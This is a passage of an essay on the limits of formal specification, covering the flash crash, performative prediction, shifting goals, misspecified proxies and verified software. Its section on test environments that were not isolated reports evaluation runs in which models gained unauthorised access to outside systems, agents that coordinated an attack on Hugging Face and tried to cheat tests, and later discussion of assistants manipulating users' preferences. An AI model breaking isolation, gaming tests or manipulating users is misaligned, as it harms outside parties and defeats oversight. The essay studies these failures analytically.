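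At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of American shares. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The price of the E-Mini fell 5.1% over the next 13 minutes, then rose 6.4% over the following 23 minutes.

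High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within seconds, were among the first to buy from the program. They then began trading the contracts among themselves. According to official figures quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but increased their holdings by only about 200.

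The fund's program counted all of this as volume. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 10,000 contracts trade in a quiet minute and the program sells 900 in the next. If volume rises eightfold, it sells 7,200, even if the extra trades are the same contracts going back and forth. Volume per minute during the crash and recovery was in fact nearly eight times higher than earlier that day. Selling in proportion to volume makes sense if heavy trading means that many people want to buy, but by 2:45:28 waiting buy orders came to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

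Formal verification would presumably have proved that the program sells at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume. Nothing in the official account suggests that the program did anything else.

The high-frequency traders also behaved as usual. Kirilenko and colleagues compared how these traders managed their holdings on 6 May and on the three days before, and found almost no significant change while prices were falling. They write that someone looking at charts of the holdings, without prices or dates, could not tell which day the crash happened. They conclude that high-frequency trading did not cause the crash but made it worse, because these traders quickly took the last contracts available at the best prices.

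The two long studies behind the claim that the fund's program set off the crash are not fully independent, because the regulators based part of their account on an early version of Kirilenko's paper. The trading data are also confidential, so other researchers are unlikely ever to check the results, and the market was unusually volatile before the program started. But the size of the program's sales is consistent with the claim. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the regulators' finding that between 2:32 and 2:45, investors selling to reduce their positions sold over 80,000 contracts net, while those buying to increase theirs bought only about 50,000. The difference is close to the roughly 35,000 contracts that the program sold in that time.

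An automatic rule at the exchange ended the fall. At 2:45:28 it paused E-Mini trading for five seconds, and prices stabilised when trading resumed. Defenders of specification can cite this rule because it needs no model of what any trader will do. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend more use of short pauses, although a single recovery cannot show how often they would work.

The pause covered only one market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 other securities were made at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Some of the selling came from stop-loss orders, which also worked as their owners had specified, triggering a sale once the price fell to a set level.

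### Test environments that were not isolated

Isolation is a useful assumption because engineers who can rely on it don't have to reason about neighbouring systems. AI companies depend on it when they test whether their models can break into computer systems, and in 2026 two of them found that the assumption had been false.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, which the company groups into three incidents, a model reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. The test instructions stated that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner that neither had noticed. The first incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found them in July. Only about one run in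 23,500 led to unauthorised access, so thousands of runs without it would have been poor evidence that the environment was sealed.

The other case involved OpenAI, which had meant to isolate the agents in one of its tests from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what happened instead. The report comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, with help from Redwood Research. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. (The investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that they call often unreliable.)

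Wijk and colleagues found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone. This matters for assume-guarantee reasoning because a result about what one agent can do does not limit what a group can do once its members communicate. Even a formal proof about each agent separately would have needed the assumption that the agents did not communicate, which was false here.

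Many of the OpenAI agents were also looking for ways to cheat the test. An assumption that holds in almost every ordinary run may fail quickly when the system inside can gain by breaking it, because the system will search for exceptions. Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006 is therefore a poor guide to how often isolation would fail with such a system.

### Programs that become part of what they model

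A program can also change its surroundings simply by working as intended. Lehman (1980), in *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, made this the basis of a classification with three types:

- An S-program has a function that a specification formally defines, like the sorting program at the start.
- A P-program solves a real-world problem approximately. According to Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017), the problem may be precisely formulated, but the solution has to approximate the real world. A weather forecasting program would fit, since the physical equations are well known but a computer can solve them only for a simplified atmosphere.
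- An E-program mechanises a human or social activity and is embedded in the world where that activity takes place.

A P-program can become less useful when the world around it changes, and an E-program can cause such a change itself. A summary of Lehman's paper, *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution* (2020), quotes him as saying that an E-program "has become a part of the world it models". A complete model of that world would therefore have to include the program and the effects of running it.

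Lehman concludes that an E-program may be formally correct but useless, or may violate its specification and still be quite satisfactory. He cares about how these programs behave in operation, and gives formal techniques a smaller role.

He also claims that engineers can keep dividing any P- or E-program until every module is an S-program, which would let them formally verify every module. But the flash crash shows that verifying each module may do little to ensure that the whole system behaves well. The rule "sell at 9% of the previous minute's volume" is precise enough to be an S-program. The trouble arose from how the modules interacted and how their combined trading affected the market.

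### Predictions that move their target

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) work out the mathematics of one kind of feedback. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. For instance, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

A model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that determine its predictions. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed probability distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace that distribution with $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution of the data that would result from deploying the model with parameters θ.

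$\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the way the world responds to a model, whereas the domain assumptions D are statements that people make about the world. People can make a mistaken domain assumption about $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, for example that it is the same for every θ.

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that its own deployment produces:

$$\theta_{PS} \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(Z;\theta)$$

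Here Z is an observation and ℓ is the loss, which measures how bad the prediction was. If engineers retrain a stable model on the new data, they get the same model.

Suppose the organisers of a yearly festival publish a forecast of θ thousand visitors, and people are more likely to come if they expect a crowd. Average attendance, in thousands, is 10 + bθ, where b is positive. Before the organisers publish any forecast, θ is 0 and 10,000 people come on average. A model fitted to those years predicts 10, with no average error. Somebody could specify "the average error is zero" and verify that the model satisfies this on all existing data.

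If b is 0.5, publishing the forecast of 10 moves the average to 15. The forecast is now 5,000 too low because the organisers published it. They retrain on the new attendance and publish 15, which moves the average to 17.5, and so on. The table shows the forecasts for three values of b, ignoring random variation from year to year.

| Forecast | b = 0.5 | b = 1.2 | b = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 10 |
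| Second | 15 | 22 | 0 |
| Third | 17.5 | 36.4 | 10 |
| Fourth | 18.75 | 53.7 | 0 |
| Eventually | approaches 20 | grows without limit | keeps alternating |

With b = 0.5, the stable forecast is 20, because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. With b = 1.2, the equation 10 + 1.2θ = θ also has a solution, but it is −50, and retraining moves the forecast away from it. A negative b means people avoid crowds, as drivers might when they hear that traffic will be heavy.

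Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for retraining to settle down. It uses three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the distribution of data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and the convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss must curve upwards. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

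$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

For a forecast of a single average with squared error as the loss, β and γ both equal 2 and ε is the absolute value of b, so the condition is that b lies between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to converge if the loss is not smooth or not strongly convex, or if ε is too large.

Later work improves on plain retraining. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, retrain on data from earlier deployments as well as the latest one, and prove that this converges for a broader class of problems. The festival with b = −1 shows why this helps. The first two attendances are 10,000 and 0. If the organisers forecast the average, 5,000, then 5,000 people come. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes another variant that penalises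 large changes from one model to the next. Both methods help when people overreact to a forecast. With b = 1.2, simple averaging or smaller steps would slow the climb but not stop it.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that methods for finding a stable model can converge to the model with the highest loss on the data it produces. Suppose a lender predicts that a fraction q of a group will default and sets its interest rates accordingly, and a fraction 0.1 + 0.8q then defaults. Repeated retraining leads to q = 0.5, which is perfectly calibrated because half the group then defaults. But the average squared error is 0.25, the highest for any prediction. The error would be only 0.10 if the lender predicted 0, since 10% would default, or 1, since 90% would.

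If a specification required only the smallest error, a default rate of 10% among the borrowers could satisfy it as well as a rate of 90%. When a prediction helps cause the outcome, R has to include which outcome people want as well as how accurately the model predicts it.

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a credit-scoring simulator. The applicants' starting details came from a real data set, but a formula determined how they changed those details in response to the bank. The flash crash is better evidence that feedback occurs outside simulations, because the fund's program set its pace according to trading volume, which its own sales had helped raise. But nobody was retraining a model during those 13 minutes, so the crash does not test the theorem.

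### Modelling the response

A defender of formal methods can reply that a response is another fact about the environment, which engineers can write into D. If the organisers know that attendance is 10 + 0.5θ, they can publish a correct forecast of 20 the first time, and the proof holds without any retraining. I think this reply is correct in principle, but whether the approach works in practice depends on how well people know the response.

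Someone writing a specification can try to derive how people will respond to a forecast from what those people want. In Perdomo's simulator, applicants want a low predicted risk of default but find it costly to change their details. Each applicant does best by shifting each detail in proportion to the weight that the bank's model gives it. If changing details becomes half as costly, the shift doubles. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, notes that many models start from people's utilities in this way, whereas performative prediction assumes only that the response is smooth. A model based on utilities can cover forecasts that nobody has published yet, but it needs correct assumptions about people's aims and costs.

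Alternatively, the organisers can measure the response directly. They cannot estimate b from data collected before deployment, because θ was 0 throughout. They have to publish at least one forecast and separate its effect from everything else that changed. Suppose the true b is 0.5, but good weather brings an extra 2,000 people in the year of the first forecast. Attendance is 17,000 rather than 15,000, so the organisers estimate b as 0.7 and next publish a forecast of 33,300. In ordinary weather, about 26,700 people come. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses the problem of detecting changes in the data that the predictions themselves cause.

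The organisers could give different towns different forecasts, chosen at random, and compare the turnout. They would have to test the whole range of forecasts they might publish, since a straight line fitted near 10 can't be relied on when the field is full. They would also have to repeat the measurement, because visitors who travelled to a half-empty festival on a bad forecast may pay less attention to the next one. Perdomo and colleagues instead assume that $\mathcal{D}$ does not change with time, so that deploying the same model twice produces the same distribution.

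Automated cars could face the same difficulty with other drivers. Suppose regulators set b_max, the hardest braking that the RSS rule expects from the car in front, from records of how people brake today. Other drivers might learn that these cars always leave a long gap and give way, and start cutting in and braking hard in front of them. If regulators respond by raising b_max, the gap grows and cutting in becomes even more tempting. Updating the rule this way is a kind of retraining, and whether b_max settles on a stable value depends on how strongly drivers respond to longer gaps.

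Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) guarantees only that the automated car will not cause an accident, so its proof might still hold even if other drivers adapted to the car in ways that led to more accidents. Regulators could also set b_max, the hardest braking RSS assumes of the car ahead, at the most that tyres and brakes physically allow. No driver can learn to exceed that, so b_max would not need to change as drivers adapt. Nondeterministic world models rely on similar physical limits. Such a limit works for braking, although it requires longer gaps, but physics sets no useful limit on how often people cut in.

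To estimate that, engineers would need to observe drivers who have had time to adapt. A test fleet of a hundred cars in a large city is too small for this, because most drivers would rarely meet one and would have little reason to change their habits. The drivers' measured response could be close to zero during the test and large once the cars were common.

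## Goals that change or are discovered in use

Drivers who adapt to automated cars change the facts that regulators work with, but the regulators still want fewer accidents. In many projects, the requirement R also changes. People may discover what they want only when they see results, a change in circumstances may give them different goals, or the system itself may change their minds. A proof that the system meets the original R remains valid, but it no longer shows that the system does what people want.

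When users abandon an early request, engineers need to know why. The specification should change if users reconsidered the request themselves, but perhaps not if the system persuaded them to drop it.

### Problems that become clear during the work

City planners faced this difficulty long before AI companies did. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) call social policy problems "wicked", unlike the "tame" problems that science developed to deal with. They argue that nobody can definitively describe a wicked problem. Poverty is one of their examples. Someone who thinks poor people lack skills will propose training, while someone who thinks the region lacks jobs will propose investment. Each description already points to a remedy, so planners can't finish describing the problem before they start on solutions.

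Rittel and Webber also argue that a plural society has no objective definition of equity by which to call a policy correct. People could therefore disagree about whether a policy is correct even if they had all seen every result.

Trying a remedy can be expensive. As they point out, a city can't build a motorway to see how it works and then easily correct it. Software is usually easier to correct, and some AI researchers made a method of this. A 1986 report by Partridge and Wilks, *Does AI have a methodology different from Software Engineering?*, contrasts two ways of working:

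- Specify, prove, implement, verify. The team states the problem completely before it writes the program.
- Run, understand, debug, edit. The team builds something, watches what it does, and changes it until it is good enough.

Writing the specification first requires that someone can say whether any given behaviour of the program is right. Partridge and Wilks think this is impossible for natural language, because ordinary speakers will produce meaningful sentences outside any set a linguist describes. They therefore want to judge natural-language programs by adequacy rather than correctness.

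They concede that this is not as good as a proof, and that specifying first would give better programs if it could be applied to AI's problems. They also admit that a version of their own cycle that yields reliable, maintainable software "is not close at hand", partly because programs tend to become more disorderly with every change.

Balzer, Cheatham and Green proposed an intermediate approach in which people run and edit the formal specification and a machine turns each version into a program. Partridge and Wilks reject this because it still needs a formal specification at every stage. Their objection is strong for English, but weaker for a lift or a tax program, where people can write a specification but expect to change it. Faster proofs would help here, because a team can more easily change its mind about a specification if verifying the new version takes a night rather than a year.

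### Nine people grading tweets

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) offers some direct evidence that people work out their criteria as they go. It introduces EvalGen, a tool for developers who want automatic tests of a language model's output. EvalGen suggests criteria in English and writes several candidate tests for each, as code or as instructions to another language model. Meanwhile, the developer marks sample outputs good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the tests that best match those marks.

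They recruited nine practitioners through a Twitter post, all with experience of building products on language models. Each had up to 40 minutes with the tool and thought aloud while using it. The task supplied was to check the output of GPT-3.5-Turbo on 100 tweets. The model had to name up to three well-known entities in each tweet, describe each in a sentence, and not extract hashtags as entities. (Participants could change the task, and one did.)

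Shankar and colleagues found that participants needed criteria to grade outputs but worked out those criteria by grading, which the researchers call "criteria drift". Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. For instance, two of them began by failing any output that contained an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

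Even though the instructions mentioned hashtags, participants disagreed about how the model should handle a tweet containing one, such as #Nike. One wanted "Nike" left out altogether, and another wanted it listed without the symbol. EvalGen gave both participants the same test, which looked for the symbol, and this matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. A third participant, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," rethought the rule on seeing the outputs.

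The study by Shankar and colleagues shows that experienced people revise even simple criteria within an hour, which should concern a team that plans to write its specification first and freeze it. Shankar and colleagues also conclude that it is impossible to determine criteria completely before people judge outputs. A study of nine volunteers can't establish that, and most of them were working on somebody else's task. They might have had firmer views about a product of their own.

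It's also unclear whether every revision was an improvement. The two participants who relaxed "all" to "most" may have realised that their first rule was too strict, or they may have got used to what the model could do and lowered their standards to match. Shankar and colleagues describe participants as reinterpreting criteria "to better fit the LLM's behavior", which fits either explanation. One participant twice marked an output bad only to be consistent with earlier grades, so the grades alone wouldn't settle the question.

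### New circumstances and new editions

Sometimes people know exactly what they want and then the world changes. Suppose a highway authority sets a limit of 55 miles an hour to save fuel during a shortage, then raises it to 65 when the shortage ends. A ticketing program written for the old limit still enforces 55 perfectly, so it now issues tickets the authority no longer wants. This is the easiest change of goal to deal with, because the authority knows about it and can state the new number.

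Real revisions are harder to classify. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and added a section about respecting users' real-world ties in October 2025. Under this section, the assistant may offer social support but should not undermine a person's ability or desire to connect with other people. Some users had by then come to treat chatbots as companions, which looks like a change in circumstances. But OpenAI said it wanted to make some of its long-standing goals more explicit. On that account, its goal had not changed, and the earlier editions had left part of it out.

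Anthropic's constitution for Claude changed more in form. The May 2023 version was a list of short principles, some of them based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The January 2026 version mostly explains why Anthropic wants the model to behave in certain ways. Anthropic had come to think that a model that understands a rule's purpose should do better in unforeseen situations, whereas a model trained to follow narrow rules rigidly may draw the wrong lesson from them.

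Anyone who measures a model's compliance with a spec has to say which edition they used. A model could satisfy every rule in the 2024 Model Spec and still encourage a lonely user to give up on other people.

### Whose preferences to serve

In the examples so far, people changed their own minds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) studies what happens when an AI system can change them. The usual mathematical model of an AI system's task contains a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a single reward function that scores each step. The paper replaces the single reward function with a family of reward functions, R_θ, where θ is a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the rest of the world.

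A designer now has to decide which R_θ scores each step. Let θ₀ be the person's state of mind at the start, θ_t the state at step t, and θ_H the state at the end. The designer could maximise any of these totals:

$$\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(\text{step } t) \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_t}(\text{step } t) \qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_H}(\text{step } t)$$

The main example is Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Bob currently hates that prospect and scores it at −100, but once converted, he scores each further conspiracy theory he is shown at +100.

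| Whose judgement counts | What the assistant does to a sceptical Bob | What this costs |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start (θ₀) | Leaves him alone | Had Bob started as a believer, it would keep him one, and convert him again if he began to doubt |
| Bob at each moment (θ_t) | Converts him, if it plans at least three steps ahead | His objection counts once and his later approval counts many times |
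| Bob at the end (θ_H) | Converts him, even if it plans only one step ahead | His objection does not count at all |

The figure of three steps comes from adding up the scores. After two steps the total is −100 + 100 = 0, and after three it is +100.

Serving the earlier preferences can be unsafe. A system that ignores later opinions may still change them, even though it seems to have no reason to. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry, and once he is a poet he hates it. The assistant has changed his preferences by pursuing the old ones, and it keeps encouraging him to write because it counts only the preferences he had before he tried it.

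Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come close to serving users' preferences of the moment, because each click expresses what the user wants at that point. Language models are commonly trained on people's comparisons of finished answers, which is closer to serving the preferences people have at the end of an interaction. This training can therefore reward a model for flattering the person who does the comparing.

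Making the system plan less far ahead gives only partial protection. An assistant that looks one step ahead and serves current preferences will not convert Bob, since doing so brings no benefit within one step. But it will still use clickbait, because the benefit is immediate and the loss of the user's trust comes later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One that they propose allows the assistant to act only if every state of mind the person could reach would judge the outcome at least as good as that of doing nothing. This protects Bob at every stage, but the only policy it permits in his case is to do nothing. It would also rule out much teaching and therapy, whenever some possible version of the student or patient would object.

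Carroll and colleagues present their tiny examples as proofs that each objective *can* fail or become uselessly cautious. The examples don't show how often this would happen in a real product. The designer in them also knows exactly how people's preferences change, which makes the problem easier than it is in practice.

The most difficult problem they raise for formal specification is that the same mathematical model can fit different stories. If the conspiracy theories are replaced with something that Bob dislikes at first but is later glad to have learned, the influence may seem desirable, even though the states, actions and scores could be identical. A specification written only in those terms cannot distinguish education from manipulation, so somebody has to state which influences are legitimate, and people disagree about that.

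### What an incomplete goal costs

Even if people's values never changed and nobody manipulated them, people might still be unable to write them all down. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes what is lost when people give a system only part of a goal and don't intervene afterward.

In their model, the world has L attributes that people care about, such as a recommender system's advertising revenue and the well-being of its users. A function U gives the true value of a state of the world, and it rises whenever any attribute rises. Resources are limited, so only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where C also rises with every attribute. The written goal, or proxy, includes only some of the attributes and rises with each of those. The system maximizes the proxy.

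The theorem depends on the set of states that are both possible and worth at least u:

$$\{\, s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u \,\}$$

Suppose that for every level of value u, the set of feasible states with true value at least u is compact, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Then a system optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually drive true value to u or below, however low u is, provided that at least one attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, then there is an incomplete proxy that can be optimized without driving true value arbitrarily low.

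As an example that is not from the paper, suppose ten units of a resource are split into amounts x and y. The true value is ln x + ln y, but the written goal rewards only x.

| x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

From each row to the next, the written goal improves while the true value gets worse. The true value has no minimum, because ln y falls without limit as y approaches zero. If x and y are measured on a logarithmic scale, the example meets the theorem's conditions exactly. If y could never fall below 1, the true value could never fall below 2.20, which is why the theorem requires the missing attribute to have a low enough minimum.

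The result also depends on the shape of the true value. If people cared about x + y instead, the system could keep moving units from y to x forever and the total would stay at 10. With logarithms, each extra unit of x adds less value than the one before, and each lost unit of y takes away more.

An incomplete goal can work well at first. Had the system started at (1, 9), rewarding x would have raised the true value from 2.20 to 3.22 before lowering it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find the same pattern in their example of a recommender system with four attributes, where the proxy includes only two. Whichever two they choose, the true value eventually falls below its starting level.

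A defender of formal methods can fairly object that most specifications set a requirement, such as "x is at least 6", rather than calling for as much x as possible. A system can meet that requirement at (6, 4), where the true value is 3.18, and need not increase x to 9.9. This is an advantage of requirements over rewards, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works on reducing risk by limiting how hard a system optimises. But (9.9, 0.1) also meets the requirement, so a proof of compliance would not rule it out unless somebody had thought of y and required a minimum amount of it.

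### When updating the goal is enough

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider letting people replace the written goal at regular intervals. Without further conditions, this doesn't help. In the worst case, the system destroys a large amount of something people value but left out of the goal, for a tiny gain in something the goal includes, before anyone checks. The only way to guarantee against a loss is to switch the system off immediately.

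The result improves if the system is efficient, so that it puts whatever it takes from y into x. People then choose the attributes for the written goal by their sensitivity, which is roughly how much true value an attribute adds per unit of resource. In the example, the sensitivities of x and y are 1/x and 1/y. At (1, 9) these are 1 and 0.11, so people should reward x, while at (9, 1) they should reward y. Near the current state, any efficient change that improves a goal chosen this way also increases true value.

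The guarantee holds only near the starting point, so people have to check on the system before it has moved too far. If the system starts at (1, 9) and is rewarded for increasing x, the true value stays above its starting level until x reaches 9. People who check when x is 4 find an improvement and can choose again, but by the time x is 9.9, the value has fallen from 2.20 to −0.01. How often people need to check therefore depends on how fast the system changes things. A weekly review may be enough for a slow system but useless for one that can transform the situation in an afternoon.

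The updates stop guaranteeing an improvement when the most sensitive attribute left out of the goal matters as much as those in it. In the example, this happens at (5, 5), the best possible point. With more attributes, the process might stop before reaching the best point.

This result assumes that people can see the whole state of the world, know which attributes they currently care about most, and can still change the goal. It also assumes that U is fixed, so it covers people who revise the written goal but not people whose values change, and least of all people whose values the system changes. If a system at (9.9, 0.1) could persuade everyone that y had never mattered, its users would see no reason to change the goal.

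### The specification trap

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues more broadly against fixed goals by combining three ideas. Facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose. Human values conflict, and no common scale ranks them. And any fixed statement of values will eventually fit badly, because capable AI systems create situations in which the words no longer mean what they did.

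He illustrates the last idea with consent. A company trains an assistant to get users' consent, by which it means explicit approval. Suppose the assistant later becomes so close to its users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. It still gets explicit approval, but people now have to ask whether that approval is freely given, a distinction the original rule did not make. This is open texture again, but here the system itself produced the doubtful case.

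According to Spizzirri, problems begin at "closure", when a specification stops being updated by the process it governs. He says periodic retraining doesn't solve this because the system still pursues a fixed target between updates. He wants systems whose values, and whose concepts for thinking about values, develop continuously through dealings with people.

He acknowledges that this argument does not rule out a fixed specification that overcomes all the difficulties at once. He also accepts that a closed specification is often adequate for a tool with a limited task and outside monitoring, and he treats it as an empirical question whether anyone can build an open one. In his view, the strongest objection to his paper is that "open specification" is a placeholder for a solution, and he agrees that this objection has force.

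Another weakness in the argument is that only one of Spizzirri's three ideas, the changing meaning of words, depends on whether the specification is fixed. A system that updates continuously still learns from what people do rather than what they ought to do, and still has to choose when their values conflict. Spizzirri grants both points. He also cites findings that language models misbehave more as agents than ordinary tests predict. Those findings fit his theory, but without an open system for comparison, they can't show that closure caused the misbehavior.

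Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result also weakens Spizzirri's case against periodic updates. In their model, a series of fixed goals is enough if people replace each one in time. The model leaves out the changes of meaning that worry Spizzirri, so it doesn't refute him, but it suggests that the interval between updates matters more than he allows. He nearly agrees when he writes that current methods get their value from updates frequent enough to keep the gap tolerable.

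### Rules for changing the goal

A good counterargument is that persuasion can't change a fixed specification. If the goal of Bob's assistant had been a rule against showing him conspiracy theories, it could never have gained by converting him, whatever he later thought of them. Spizzirri lists the corresponding dangers of an open system. Its values may drift away from human ones in ways that are hard to detect, somebody may manipulate the process, and people may be unable to tell healthy development from drift.

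People sometimes want a goal fixed because they expect to change their minds. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. If the assistant always follows the latest instruction, it can't do what she first asked. But if it never accepts a change, she can't correct a mistake or end the diet when a doctor tells her it's no longer necessary.

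A reasonable answer is to allow changes but specify how they happen. Alice could agree at the start that she may lift the ban with a week's notice. This would stop an impulsive order but still let her follow the doctor's advice. For a system with many users, the rules might name who can approve a change, require the approvers to hear from people who haven't been using the system, and forbid the system from pushing for an easier goal. In the grading study, such a rule might require asking someone who hadn't seen the model's outputs whether "most" was acceptable in place of "all".

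Some of these rules are easy to specify formally, even when the goal they protect is not. "No change takes effect until seven days after two named people have signed it" refers only to dates and signatures, so a verifier could prove that a program obeys it. The ban on campaigning is much harder to specify because it again requires deciding which influences are legitimate. For example, an assistant could give Alice the required week of notice but use that week to sway her decision by telling her that her health is fine.

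A team can also plan for the work each change creates. Revising R may break the entailment D, S ⊢ R, so the team has to repeat the proof. It should also recheck the assumptions in D, since whatever made people revise the goal may have made some of them false.

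## Narrowing the system until it can be specified

A rule about dates and signatures can protect Alice's diet without defining healthy food. Much of the successful work in formal methods is similarly narrow. Engineers choose one property to prove about one bounded part of a system, so that they can list what the proof depends on. Defenders of formal methods can therefore grant that nobody knows how to specify peace or harm, and still point to computers that are much harder to break into because engineers specified a narrower property.

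### Ways to make the problem smaller

One way to narrow the system is to specify a component instead of the whole. A hospital could not write down everything its computers should do, but their operating system's kernel offers a short list of operations whose correct behavior does not depend on medicine.

Engineers can also prohibit certain events instead of defining good outcomes. "No program writes to another program's memory" is much easier to state than "the computers serve the hospital well". A claim that the system meets the requirement is also easier to refute, since one recorded violation is enough. But a computer that never starts would obey the prohibition, just as a reverse-thrust lock that never opens satisfies a rule that it open "only when" certain conditions hold.

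Designers can also restrict where the system operates. Jackson's lift only moves up and down a shaft, so a handful of facts about motors and sensors were enough to derive the requirement R from the specification S. If it carried passengers through the streets instead, the domain assumptions D would also have to cover cyclists, ice and crowds.

### A kernel and a compiler

Microkernels and compilers have all five features that Dodds finds in the most useful specifications, so narrowing should work best for them. The standard examples are the microkernel seL4 and the C compiler CompCert.

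Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal verification of an OS kernel*, proved that seL4's C code does only what an abstract specification of the kernel allows, whatever calls and interrupts arrive. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, list some consequences, including that the kernel has no buffer overflows. These errors let a program write past the end of the space reserved for some data, and attackers often use them to take control.

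In their proof, Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the boot code, the cache management and the hardware all worked correctly.

The assumption about hardware is the hardest to check. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals from a British research funder, points out that manufacturers typically describe a processor's instructions only in prose. These documents run to hundreds of pages, and people discover the ambiguities in them when two processors behave differently. A verifier who writes a mathematical model of the processor has to resolve those ambiguities, and may resolve them differently from the manufacturer.

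CompCert's theorem concerns the translation of C programs into assembly code. If the compiler reports no error and the C program never does anything that the C language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, then the assembly code behaves as the C program does. The proof, described in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (Leroy, 2009), depends on accurate mathematical descriptions of C and the assembly language, and on the soundness of the software that checked it. At that time, CompCert also relied on unverified programs to read the source text and to turn the assembly code into an executable file.

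If the software in an insulin pump reads past the end of an array, its behaviour is undefined, and CompCert's theorem does not limit what the compiled program may do. Even without undefined behaviour, software that calculates the wrong dose will compile to a program that calculates the same wrong dose.

Klein and colleagues had to assume a correct compiler in their seL4 proof, and a verified compiler could justify that assumption. This is assume-guarantee reasoning again, with one proof establishing what the other assumes. The proofs can be combined only if C programs have the same meaning in both, so someone must first compare two large mathematical descriptions of C.

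Even these small systems took a lot of work. According to ARIA, seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person-year, and CompCert took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof.

### Bugs at the edge of the proof

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested how reliable narrow proofs are by looking for bugs in three verified distributed systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent with one another even when messages go missing or machines crash.

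"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or give clients wrong results. Eleven were in the "shim", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the disk and the rest of the operating system. The other five were in the specifications and the verification tools. None were in the verified protocols, which are the hardest part of such a system to get right.

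Defenders of formal methods can use this result to argue that the proofs seem to have worked, since all the bugs were outside the verified code. Critics can use it to argue that a server crash is just as bad for the customer wherever the bug was. Suppose a proof assumes that the network delivers each message at most once, but the shim uses a network service that sometimes delivers duplicates. The verified code then does something its developers never considered, because of a fault in a line that looks too routine to check.

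Fonseca and colleagues built a testing tool aimed at the edges of the verified code, and it could detect 13 of the 16 bugs found in the three research systems. An engineer who knows a proof's assumptions therefore knows where to start testing, an advantage that unverified software doesn't offer. We can't estimate from these 16 bugs how often verified software fails, and nobody knows how many bugs the search missed.

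### Attacking a quadcopter

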